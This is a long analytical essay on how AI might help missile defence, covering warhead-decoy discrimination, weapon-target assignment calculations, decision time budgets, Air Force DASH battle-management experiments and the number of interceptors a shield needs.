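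The strength of a radar echo depends on the object's shape and angle. Engineers express it as a radar cross-section, the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. For a sphere much larger than the wavelength, the cross-section is π*r*² from every direction. For a cylinder of radius *a* and length *l* seen from the side, it is 2π*al*²/*λ*. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a sphere half a metre across has a steady cross-section of about 0.2 m², while that of a cylinder of the same width and 5 m long, roughly like a spent rocket stage, reaches up to about 1,300 m² whenever it turns side-on. A radar that uses a wide range of frequencies can also distinguish features along an object's length. With the 1 GHz bandwidth that Wei and colleagues simulate, it can separate features 15 cm apart, enough to divide a metre-long warhead into six or seven slices.

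An attacker can respond to all these measurements by building decoys that look like the warhead. The American Physical Society describes another method, which is to vary the shapes, coatings and balance of the objects so that they all look different and the warhead doesn't stand out. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release it among empty ones, or break up the last rocket stage so that its fragments resemble a warhead on radar. North Korea has shown that it can break up a stage on purpose. US intelligence judged in 1999 that Russia and China had worked on such measures for decades and would probably sell them.

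### What trained classifiers have achieved

Published experiments show that trained software can recognise shapes and motions very well when the data come from a simulator.

*Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data* (Byl, Demers and Rietman, 2010) reports work funded by the US Army on identifying objects with a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between classes from labelled examples. The researchers generated radar echoes for 20,000 objects, divided equally among cylinders, blunt-nosed cones, spheres and flat polygons. With two radar frequencies combined, the classifier misidentified 0.6% of the cylinders, 4.7% of the cones, 4.4% of the polygons and none of the spheres. It needed about a thousandth of the computation of the statistical method they compared it with.

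Those error rates are low, but the classes are shapes, and shape alone may not reveal which object is the warhead. If an attacker hides a warhead in a round balloon and surrounds it with empty ones, a classifier can correctly label every object as a sphere, and the defender still won't know which balloon holds the warhead.

*Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulated how the infrared brightness of cones, cylinders and other simple shapes would vary over time when seen from the ground. It produced 5,120 samples, each 80 seconds long, in eight classes that combined shape with motion. A neural network trained on labelled samples classified 86.2% correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing, which suggests that even a single point of light carries a lot of information about the object.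 The network still got about one sample in seven wrong, and the simulated data were probably easier to classify than real sensor data, because every object started at the same temperature and the signal left out the detector's own response and the infrared glow of the sky. The samples were also longer than the minute or so for which a GMD kill vehicle observes its target.

Wei and colleagues studied how to combine classifications from several radars. They simulated five radars tracking warheads, decoys and debris over 280 seconds of midcourse flight, with added noise. Each radar classified the object on its own, and a central program then weighted the five results by how reliable each radar's data seemed at that moment. The method worked with several kinds of classifier. Such weighting is useful in practice because a radar's view of an object can be clear at one moment and poor the next.

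All three teams tested their classifiers on the same kind of simulated data they had used for training, and no opponent redesigned the decoys to beat the software. The results show that the signals carry useful information if objects behave as the simulator assumes, but they don't give an error rate for a real attack. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) credits AI with merging sensor data and picking out unusual patterns but gives no error rates.

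### What a good classifier would be worth

Suppose five warheads arrive among 15 decoys, and the defender has ten interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of destroying its target.

If the defender can't tell warheads from decoys, it fires one interceptor at each of ten objects chosen at random. On average, 2.5 of those objects are warheads, and the defence destroys 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 of them, so 3.25 warheads get through.

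With perfect discrimination, the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead. Each warhead survives with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so on average 0.45 warheads get through.

Now give the defender a classifier that flags 90% of warheads and 20% of decoys. On average it flags 4.5 warheads and 3 decoys, 7.5 objects in all. Each gets one interceptor, and the remaining 2.5 interceptors give a third of the flagged objects a second shot. The leakers are then:

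- 0.5 warheads that the classifier missed;
- 0.9 from the 3 flagged warheads that get one shot (3 × 0.3);
- 0.135 from the 1.5 flagged warheads that get two (1.5 × 0.09).

The total is about 1.5, less than half the number without discrimination, and the defender has bought no extra interceptors. Few other improvements to a missile defence could achieve as much through software alone.

The attacker can offset this classifier by packing more decoys, but it would need about 67 instead of 15 to raise the expected number of leakers back to 3.25. That may not be hard if the decoys are foil balloons. But if they have to carry spin motors and heaters to fool the classifier one time in five, 67 of them could take up a serious share of the missile's payload. So a classifier can be useful even when decoys sometimes fool it, because it forces the attacker to use heavier ones.

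Disguising the warheads works better for the attacker. If the classifier flags only half of them but still flags 20% of the 15 decoys, the expected number of warheads that get through rises to about 2.8. If warheads and decoys look exactly alike to the sensors, the classifier flags both at the same rate, which is no better for the defender than choosing at random. More computing power can't help then, because the sensor data contain no difference to find.

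### Scarce and falsified training data

The main objection to using AI to identify decoys is that rivals control the data a classifier would need to learn from. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this argument on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Winter-Levy accepts that machine learning might help tell warheads from decoys. But it would need large, reliable datasets about decoys, and America's adversaries have strong reasons to hide that information. They could also stage misleading missile tests to "poison" the data, if they expect the United States to be watching.

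Data for training a classifier to tell warheads from decoys are scarce. Forecast International notes that most are secret and doubts that enough exist even in classified form. American flight tests haven't supplied what is missing. When GMD tests have included decoys, the decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference, according to the American Physical Society. As of 2021, no GMD test had included complex countermeasures. In every successful intercept, the timing ensured that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Training a classifier on those flights would do little to prepare it for effective disguises.

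Rivals also needn't reveal much about their decoys. A decoy built to look like a warhead may need a flight test, but a country could probably test a balloon that encloses a warhead at a ground facility, where no foreign sensor would observe it. North Korea said it tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy in June 2024, but that flight probably failed.

Falsified data could do more harm than missing data. If a rival used it to make decoys look like warheads and warheads look like decoys, the classifier might flag 80% of the 15 decoys but only 10% of the five warheads. The number of warheads expected to get through would then rise to about 4.7, compared with 3.25 if the defender chose targets at random. Lockheed Martin wants its next interceptor to refine its guidance continually from flight and sensor data, which would make it important to check where those data came from.

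Such a complete reversal would be hard to arrange, though. When a test missile re-enters the atmosphere, air resistance slows the light objects more than the heavy one, so a defender who watches the re-entry can correct the labels. The attacker also learns less from a misleading test about how its real configuration would perform. It would probably do better to keep its best decoys hidden. The attacker can also interfere with the radar during the attack itself. *Recognition of Micro-Motion Jamming Based on Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Network* describes jammers that add a false wobble to a radar echo, which would corrupt the signal that motion classifiers rely on.

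Supporters of AI have a good reply to the shortage of examples, which is to simulate them. The physics of heat and radar is well known, so engineers can calculate how an object of any shape, coating and spin would look, including objects that no rival has flown. They can train a classifier on millions of variations and test it on designs they left out. Researchers already do something similar in neighbouring fields. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) uses three-dimensional models of tanks and other military vehicles, taken from the internet, to generate radar images for training. *An Infrared Sequence Image Generating Method for Target Detection and Tracking* (Huang, Hui and Sun, 2022) places simulated aircraft against real infrared backgrounds, because real sequences are expensive and ordinary simulations aren't realistic enough.

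Researchers can check simulated radar images of tanks against a public collection of real ones, but there is no public equivalent for warheads and decoys in space. The Pentagon's own simulations have also been weak. The American Physical Society reports that the Missile Defense Agency built its models of enemy missiles in-house, without validation by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office judged that the simulations lagged behind realistic threats in countermeasures, debris and size of attack. Forecast International calls synthetic data "a gamble" for this reason. Simulation can cover tricks the defenders have thought of, and AI may help them think of more, but the reliability of a good score still depends on how accurate the simulator is.

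The other reply is to use several sensors at once, so that a decoy has to match the warhead's radar return, heat and motion together for 20 minutes. The physics is sound, and it makes simple balloons much less attractive. The gain depends on how the defender combines the sensor readings. Suppose there are two independent sensors, each as good as the classifier that flags 90% of warheads and 20% of decoys. If the defender fires only at objects that both sensors flag, it fires at just 4% of decoys, but also at only 81% of warheads. The expected number of warheads that get through falls only from about 1.5 to 1.3. Weighting the evidence, as Wei and colleagues do, should work better than this crude rule.

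To tell warheads from decoys, a 2012 National Academies study recommended long, simultaneous observation by infrared sensors and X-band radars, which use short wavelengths and resolve fine detail, with a continuous data link to the kill vehicle. GMD isn't yet equipped for this. The American Physical Society says it still lacks continuous X-band coverage and has limited ability to combine its radar data with the kill vehicle's observations. Its one large X-band radar has too narrow a view to track several missiles at once. An attacker could also blind many of the sensors at the same time. A one-megaton nuclear explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km wide that would block the main tracking radars.

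The strength of the two replies therefore depends on the opponent. The Pentagon's testers say GMD can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, and trained classifiers could plausibly widen the range of decoys it can handle. There is much less reason for confidence against a country with decades of practice. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2010 that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise could in principle field countermeasures that the defence could not handle at any reasonable extra cost. A Federation of American Scientists summary also quotes JASON as acknowledging that much remained to be learned about how well such countermeasures would work in practice.

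As a remedy, JASON proposed that an independent agency run a programme of countermeasure tests. Such tests would suit AI well because the United States could fly its own decoys past its own sensors and label every object correctly. It has studied decoys since about 1960, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. If one team built the decoys and another trained the classifier without seeing them, the results would be a far better guide to performance in a real attack than another few points of accuracy in a simulator.

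## Choosing which interceptor to fire, and when

After a defence has picked out the objects that are probably warheads, it has to divide its interceptors among them. Operations researchers have studied this problem, called weapon-target assignment, since the 1950s, and ordinary computers now do the arithmetic very well. Stronger AI can add little to the arithmetic, but it could help more by supplying the numbers that go into it, and perhaps by saving some seconds before and after it.

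### Three missiles and four interceptors

Suppose three missiles are approaching a base. One will destroy something worth 10 (such as a command centre), another something worth 5, and the third something worth 1 (perhaps an empty hangar). The defender has four interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7.

The missile aimed at the hangar will arrive first, so a hurried crew fires two interceptors at it. The crew then fires the other two at the missile aimed at the command centre and has none left for the third. A missile survives two shots with probability 0.09, so the expected loss is

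(1 × 0.09) + (10 × 0.09) + (5 × 1) = 5.99

The best choice is to leave the hangar to its fate and fire two interceptors at each of the other missiles:

(10 × 0.09) + (5 × 0.09) + (1 × 1) = 2.35

The expected loss falls by about 60% with the same weapons. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the general form. The defender chooses the numbers *x*ᵢⱼ to minimise

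∑ⱼ *V*ⱼ × ∏ᵢ (1 - *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

without firing more interceptors of any type than it has:

∑ⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *W*ᵢ for every *i*

The index *j* numbers the incoming missiles and *i* the types of interceptor. *V*ⱼ is the value at stake if missile *j* gets through. *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor of type *i* destroys missile *j*, *x*ᵢⱼ is how many of that type the defender fires at it (a whole number, zero or more), and *W*ᵢ is the stock of type *i*. The product (∏) is the chance that missile *j* survives everything fired at it, and the sum (∑) adds up the expected losses from all the missiles.

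A simple "greedy" rule solves the example by assigning the interceptors one at a time, each to the target where it prevents the most expected loss. The first prevents a loss of 7 at the command centre, the second 3.5 at the target worth 5, the third another 2.1 at the command centre, and the last another 1.05 at the target worth 5. This is the best assignment, and Ahuja and colleagues note that the greedy rule always finds the best one when all the interceptors are identical. A pocket calculator would be enough for a battery with a single type of interceptor and equal chances against every missile.

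The rule can perform badly when the interceptors differ. Suppose missiles A and B each threaten something worth 10. A long-range interceptor has a 0.9 chance of destroying A and a 0.8 chance of destroying B. A short-range one has a 0.8 chance of destroying A but cannot reach B. The greedy rule fires the long-range interceptor at A, because that prevents an expected loss of 9. The short-range one can then only fire at A too, so B gets through and the total expected loss is 10.2. Firing the short-range interceptor at A and the long-range one at B would cut that to 4. Golden Dome would constantly face this situation if it pooled many kinds of interceptor.

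### How fast computers can solve it

With 20 different interceptors and 20 missiles, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, ways to assign the interceptors to the missiles, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than three billion years to try them all. The computer cannot treat each missile separately either, because the value of a second shot depends on the first, and every interceptor sent to one missile is unavailable for the rest. The problem belongs to a class called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that solves every case exactly without the running time growing extremely fast as the numbers increase.

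Most cases are much easier to solve than the worst one, and Ahuja and colleagues called the problem "well-solved". They tested their methods on random problems with kill probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, because the real data are secret. On a 2003 desktop computer, their most capable exact method took 51 seconds for 40 weapons and 40 targets but more than 16 hours for 80 of each. Their approximate method handled 200 of each in 1.1 seconds and came within 0.001% of the best possible result. It starts from a good assignment and keeps looking for swaps that improve it, such as moving one interceptor from target A to target B and another from B to C.

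Exact methods have since caught up. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports exact answers in seconds to problems that used to take hours, and its method can handle 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Time-sensitive military problems of this kind typically need an answer within a few seconds, according to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025), so the available software is already about fast enough for a fixed list of targets.

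Reinforcement learning instead trains a program by having it play a simulated battle millions of times and rewarding choices that lead to less damage. The training is slow, but the finished network produces an assignment almost at once. Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, got near-optimal assignments 1,000 times faster than a conventional optimiser. But that optimiser predates Bertsimas and Paskov's method, and the paper covers the attacker's problem of distributing hypersonic weapons among targets when the defence might intercept some of them, although both sides can use the same technique.

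*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) tests the defender's version in a simulation where 50 drones attack three zones of different value, and four weapons have to turn, aim, fire and recharge. The defender sees only noisy estimates of each drone's position, size and explosive load. After 80 million training steps, a small network allowed less damage on average than a hand-written rule did over hundreds of simulated attacks. This suggests learning can help when a weapon's aiming time, which the formula above leaves out, matters as much as its kill probability. The test was fairly easy, though, because the drones followed fixed paths whatever the defence did, and the network was compared with a rule of thumb instead of a good optimiser.

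In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) use a general-purpose language model to assign interceptors to targets. At set moments, their simulation at the German Aerospace Center sends the model the positions, speeds and priorities of everything in the scene, and the model returns an assignment. Ordinary guidance equations steer the interceptors in between. They argue that conventional methods require engineers to decide beforehand how much weight to give distance, closing speed and the importance of each target, and that weights that suit one attack may be wrong for another. They report more consistent and adaptable assignments from the language model, but they make the generous assumption that a central coordinator knows where everything is.

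They are right that an algorithm can't work out from radar data that a hospital matters twice as much as a fuel depot, so the weights have to be supplied to it. But a commander can set most of the weights before an attack, when there are hours to check a general model's suggestions. Such a model would probably be more useful then than in choosing each shot.

Wrong inputs do far more harm than a slightly imperfect assignment. If the tracking software swaps the labels of the most and least dangerous of the three missiles, the optimiser fires two interceptors at the missile heading for the hangar, two at the middle one and none at the missile heading for the command centre. The expected loss is then 10.54, compared with 5.99 for the crew that fired in order of arrival. So if AI improves the choice of shots, it will mostly do so by improving discrimination and the estimates of where each missile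 will land.

A broken network causes a different problem, because these optimisers assume that one computer has all the information. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for units that know only their own weapons and share only a list of targets and their values. Each unit bids the amount by which its shot would reduce the expected loss. The units accept all the bids that don't conflict, then bid again. The method is a fixed rule and needs no training. In simulations it gave better assignments than two earlier methods and used fewer messages, which matters because an enemy can locate a unit by its radio signals.

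### Firing again after a look

So far we have assumed that the defender commits all its interceptors at once. It does much better with shoot-look-shoot. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) traces research on this approach back more than 50 years.

In the example of the three missiles, the best plan with one look is to fire a single interceptor at each of the two most valuable missiles and keep two in reserve:

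- With probability 0.49 both hit, the reserve goes to the missile aimed at the hangar, and the expected loss is 0.09.
- With probability 0.21 only the missile aimed at the target worth 5 survives. Both remaining interceptors go to it, for an expected loss of 1.45.
- With probability 0.21 only the missile aimed at the command centre survives. It gets both, and the expected loss is 1.9.
- With probability 0.09 both survive, each gets one more shot, and the expected loss is 5.5.

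The weighted average is 1.24, about half of the 2.35 that the best single salvo achieves. Better assignment software could not improve the single-salvo figure, because 2.35 is already the optimum. To reach 1.24, the defender needs a reliable way to see whether the first shots hit and enough time to fire again. Faster software is therefore much more valuable if the seconds it saves give the defender time for those second shots.

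### Where the seconds go

Whether people are too slow depends on how much time the sensors and interceptors leave for a decision. The table gives rough time budgets for three cases.

The midcourse case is the 40-minute flight from North Korea to Boston, and the defence has to hit the missile by minute 35. Radars need until minute 10 to build a good track, and the interceptor then takes ten minutes to travel about 4,000 km. The boost-phase case is a solid-fuelled ICBM that burns for three minutes. Sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor 500 km away takes two minutes to reach it, including 40 seconds of acceleration to 5 km/s. The last case is a medium-range missile flying towards a base at 3 km/s. A radar finds it 300 km away, and an interceptor averaging 1.5 km/s has to meet it at least 30 km from the base.

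| | ICBM in midcourse | Solid-fuelled ICBM in boost | Missile attacking a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts at | Launch | Launch | Radar contact |
| Last useful interception | 35 min | 3 min | 90 s |
| Detecting and tracking | 10 min | 45 s | 10 s |
| Communication | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Computation | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Interceptor flight | 10 min | 2 min | 20 s |
| Left for human judgement | 14 min 55 s | 10 s | 55 s |

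In all three cases the interceptor's flight takes far longer than the computation. Making the software a thousand times faster would save about two seconds. Even relaying the radio signal through a satellite in geostationary orbit adds only about a quarter of a second. Converting, checking and queuing messages between systems built by different companies would take up most of the three seconds, and a common data format might save as much of that time as AI would.

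People are too slow in the boost phase against a solid-fuelled missile. An operator would have ten seconds to decide, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to understand the reason for firing. Removing the operator would save those ten seconds and extend a fast interceptor's reach by roughly 40 km, at the rate the American Physical Society estimates. A liquid-fuelled missile that burned for five minutes would leave 110 seconds to decide, even if detection and tracking took 20 seconds longer. That is still uncomfortably short, but a trained crew could exercise some judgement in that time.

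In midcourse, a crew that plans to fire once has nearly 15 minutes to decide. If it wants to check the result of the first shot before firing again, the two interceptor flights take 20 minutes and judging the first result might take two, which leaves about three minutes for both firing decisions. A slower crew could still fire once, but it would not have time for a second shot if the first missed.

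The base has 55 seconds for one missile, which is adequate. If 12 missiles arrive together, it has less than five seconds for each, which is too little for anyone to assess them all properly. Assignment software helps most in this situation, where people are too slow because there are too many decisions. But it can't give the base time to check whether the first interceptor hit before firing another. For that, the first interceptor would have to launch when the missile was about 315 km away, before the radar had detected it. A longer-range radar or a satellite track would help this base more than a faster computer.

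A shortage of human time is an argument for automation in general, but only sometimes for stronger AI. A fixed rule can fire within ten seconds just as well as a trained network can. AI might be better at judging, in those ten seconds, whether the launch is an attack and which interceptor has the best chance of stopping it.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but think its planners have paid too little attention to how shots will be chosen. An orbiting interceptor can hit a boosting missile only while it passes within range, and in a large attack several interceptors might be able to reach each of hundreds of missiles. They conclude that there would be no time for a human decision on each shot, and propose that people write and rehearse the firing rules in advance. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection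 can set off a public warning in seconds without human approval. The comparison is useful but limited, because a false warning sends people to shelters unnecessarily, whereas a mistaken shot could hit another country's satellite launch.

Their examples of past failures also complicate the claim that people are too slow. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them and had plenty of time to decide what to do, but it could not tell why they were there, and nobody had the authority to act. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and the base fired no interceptor. Tower 22 needed better identification, which AI might have helped provide.

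General Guetlein said in September 2026 that the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would decide that the threat has accelerated, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the shift to more automation. How well people can supervise a system in its automatic mode is a separate problem.

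### What the command software has shown

Besides checking the software, Golden Dome's first two large tests tried out sensor-to-weapon links that don't exist today, according to Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, then the programme's deputy director, quoted by DefenseScoop. He described the test ranges as the biggest the Pentagon had ever used for this. One test took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Companies with contracts attended, as did others whose products aren't yet part of any official programme. Guetlein called the results very promising but gave few details, so outsiders don't know how many targets the software handled, how often it chose well, or how long it took.

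According to Thomas, the consortium behind this software had hoped to have a system ready for testing by the summer, and Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman are taking part in the wider effort. The June test fits that timetable, though it isn't clear how much of the consortium's software the test used. Gibson promised bigger and more complex tests over the following year if Congress provides the money.

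Gopalaswamy and Dant are less impressed by the Pentagon's purchases so far. They searched the contract awards for a rule that connects sensors to weapons, a model for rehearsing it or a test that would prove it works, and found none. The awards went to hardware such as interceptors and launches. This finding doesn't contradict Gibson, because a test can show that data travel from a new radar to an old launcher without showing how the launcher should use them.

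The American island of Guam has the same problem on a smaller scale, with several Army and Navy systems defending it. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had demonstrated a battle management prototype at Fort Bliss, Texas, in a simulation of Guam. The software merged data from the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's air-defence command network into one picture. It followed hundreds of tracks and recommended which weapon to use against each threat, based on thousands of earlier simulations and the number of interceptors left. The company says it connected the system to the Army's laboratory within 24 hours of arriving.

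This is a vendor's account of its own product during a competition for the contract. It gives no error rates, no count of the simulated missiles that got through, and no comparison with the recommendations of the software already in use. It does plausibly describe what takes up operators' time now, which is handling documents, voice calls, text messages and calculations by hand. Replacing those with one shared display could save minutes, mostly by combining the data, whatever method is then used to choose the shots.

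### Battle managers against AI tools

The US Air Force has published more numbers than Golden Dome has. Since 2025 it has run experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software companies build tools and military battle managers try them in simulated combat. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made the work seven times faster without adding mistakes.

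The DASH 2 wargame, in July 2025, came closest to weapon-target assignment. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write software that ranks the available weapons for destroying a given target. Battle managers worked through a scenario without the software and then with it. One participant said a task took about ten minutes without it. Most of the scenario concerned attacking enemy forces, but DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) notes that it also included ship-based weapons and THAAD, an Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles.

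The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that AI made recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy on a par with people's. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time, though the Air Force said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Claude said people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

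The reported speed-up depends on what one counts. John Ohlund, the Air Force colonel in charge, said the AI was 16 times faster. By Claude's figures, it was 120 times faster at delivering a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. The larger numbers overstate the software's advantage, because a commander carries out only one plan for each target. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. Nobody defending a base could read 300 options in 55 seconds, so the quality of the top option matters much more than the number of options.

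DASH 3, held that autumn with American, Canadian and British personnel, compared people with AI tools at drawing up whole courses of action, such as how to protect a disabled ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. Henley's official Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best AI tool took less than a minute and 97% of its plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable.

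Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone used unclassified stand-ins for real weapons data, after reading about 20 pages of briefing material. The company behind the 97% tool had reworked all of that material so its software could process it. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance, so the best human team might have done considerably better than 48%. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

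Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Under pressure, people forgot parts of the briefing that the software retained. A real attack would also be unfamiliar and stressful, and a crew defending the United States might have to use weapons from services it had never worked with. The experiments are decent evidence that AI helps with planning under those conditions.

The DASH experiments provide much less evidence about firing interceptors. The time available to decide certainly differs between air and space, although Major Erik Murdock, a Space Force officer, said after a later DASH that the decision-making challenges in the two are "identical", as quoted in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The unaided crews took between ten minutes and an hour over each task, so the tasks belong to the planning around a battle. In the last minute before impact,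 air-defence batteries already rely on software, and DASH never tested the new tools against that software.

Combining several tools is harder than making one work. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, in which three programs from different companies worked in sequence, each passing its results to the next. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons to them, and the third drew up courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour to complete one task, but with the tools completed five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data and had not given error rates. Error rates will matter more here than in the earlier experiments, because mistakes accumulate from one program to the next. If each program were right 90% of the time and their errors were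 independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

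## How many interceptors a shield needs and what they cost

Software that assigns interceptors to targets is useful only while the defence has interceptors left. GMD has 44, and its operators would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead, so about ten such objects would use them all. If 100 warheads arrived with no decoys, and every interceptor hit a different one, 56 would still get through.

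Against a large attack, the number of interceptors limits a shield more than detection, discrimination or decisions do, and that number depends mostly on the price of each interceptor. The argument for AI depends on the other three being the main limit, which may well be true when a handful of missiles arrive among good decoys.

### Stopping 100 warheads

Suppose the defender can afford as many interceptors as it likes, and each has a kill probability of 0.7. If it fires two at each of 100 warheads, each warhead has a 9% chance of surviving, so about nine get through. The chance of stopping all 100 is 0.91^100, or about 0.008%. The table gives the results for other numbers of shots, and for a kill probability of 0.85.

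| Shots per warhead | Leakers, *p* = 0.7 | Chance of none | Leakers, *p* = 0.85 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.008% | 2.3 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6% | 0.3 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 44% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 78% | 0.01 | 99% |

For at least an even chance of stopping all 100, the defender needs five shots at each, or 500 interceptors. If AI raised the kill probability to 0.85, three shots at each would be enough, or 300 interceptors. A GMD interceptor costs about $70 million, according to the American Physical Society, so needing 200 fewer would save about $14 billion.

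AI mainly improves target selection, so it could raise the kill probability from 0.7 to 0.85 only if interceptors now pick the wrong object about 18% of the time and AI corrects every one of those mistakes. Even at 0.85, the defender would need almost seven times as many interceptors as GMD has.

The same improvement is more useful to a government with a more modest aim. With two shots per warhead, it cuts the expected number of warheads that get through from nine to about two, which would be a large gain for a country trying to save most of its air bases from conventional missiles.

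Small attacks are hard to stop completely too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) calculates that a defence with a 95% chance of stopping each of five warheads would let at least one through 23% of the time. In the 1990s the Pentagon wanted 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an attack, with four interceptors for each target. Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999) calculates that for 20 warheads this standard amounts to a 67% chance of stopping them all, so at least one would get through in a third of such attacks.

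### When every shot fails for the same reason

The table assumes that interceptors fail independently. Wilkening separates failures of a single interceptor from those that spoil every shot at a warhead:

*K* = *P* × (1 - (1 - *p*)^*n*)

*K* is the chance of destroying the warhead with *n* shots. *P* is the chance that the shared parts of the defence work: the sensors find and track the warhead, the software classifies it as a warhead, and the command system passes the data on. Firing more interceptors raises *K* towards *P* but never above it.

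If *P* is 0.95, at least five of the 100 warheads get through on average, however many interceptors the defender fires. The chance of stopping them all is at most 0.95^100, or 0.6%. Even if *P* is 0.99, that chance is at most 37%. Wilkening thought that new sensors might achieve a *P* of 0.95 or even 0.99 against simple missiles, but left open how far countermeasures would reduce *P*.

Classification is part of *P*, so better discrimination raises a limit that extra interceptors cannot. It also reduces the number of interceptors needed. Suppose each of the 100 warheads comes with five decoys. Without discrimination, a defender that wants five shots at every object needs 3,000 interceptors. With a classifier that flags 90% of warheads and 20% of decoys as warheads, the defender has 190 objects to shoot at and needs only 950 interceptors. But it doesn't shoot at the ten warheads that the classifier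 misses. The defender can lower the classifier's threshold to catch more of them, but it would then shoot at more decoys.

Software can also cause interceptors to fail together. If every interceptor takes its target from the same classifier, one disguise that fools the classifier defeats the whole salvo. Interceptors can share hardware faults too. A GMD interceptor failed in a 2013 flight test because of a battery problem that apparently affected both types of interceptor then in service, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. Earlier, less demanding tests had not revealed the problem.

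Interceptors can also fail in war for reasons nobody planned for. When Wilkening wrote, designers expected a single interceptor to succeed 80 to 85% of the time. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot system apparently succeeded only 9 to 25% of the time, and possibly less, because badly built Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved on the way down. At a 20% success rate, about 33 of the 100 warheads would get through even with five shots at each.

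### Why orbiting interceptors come in thousands

An interceptor in orbit can reach a missile in the boost phase without a base next to the enemy. But in low orbit it can't stay over one place. It circles the earth in about 90 minutes and spends most of that time over oceans and countries that aren't launching missiles.

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many satellites this requires, using a model that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. It divides the area that the satellites pass over by the area that one interceptor can reach in time:

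*N* = *M* × 4*R*² sin *L* / (*vt* + *r*)²

*N* is the number of interceptors in orbit and *M* the number of missiles launched together. *R* is the earth's radius, about 6,378 km, and *L* the highest latitude the satellites must cover. *v* is the interceptor's speed, *t* its available flight time, and *r* the radius of the missiles' launch area.

China's silo field near Hami has 110 silos within a radius of 25 km, at a latitude of about 42 degrees. Lair and colleagues estimate that the missiles there burn for 190 seconds. If an interceptor starts 45 seconds after a missile's launch and flies at 4 km/s, it can travel 580 km in the remaining 145 seconds. The formula gives 300 satellites in orbit for every one within reach. Stopping all 110 missiles would take about 33,000 satellites, assuming one shot at each missile and no misses. A second shot at each would double the number.

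The American Physical Society made its own estimates for North Korea. It compared the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, with the newer solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170:

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
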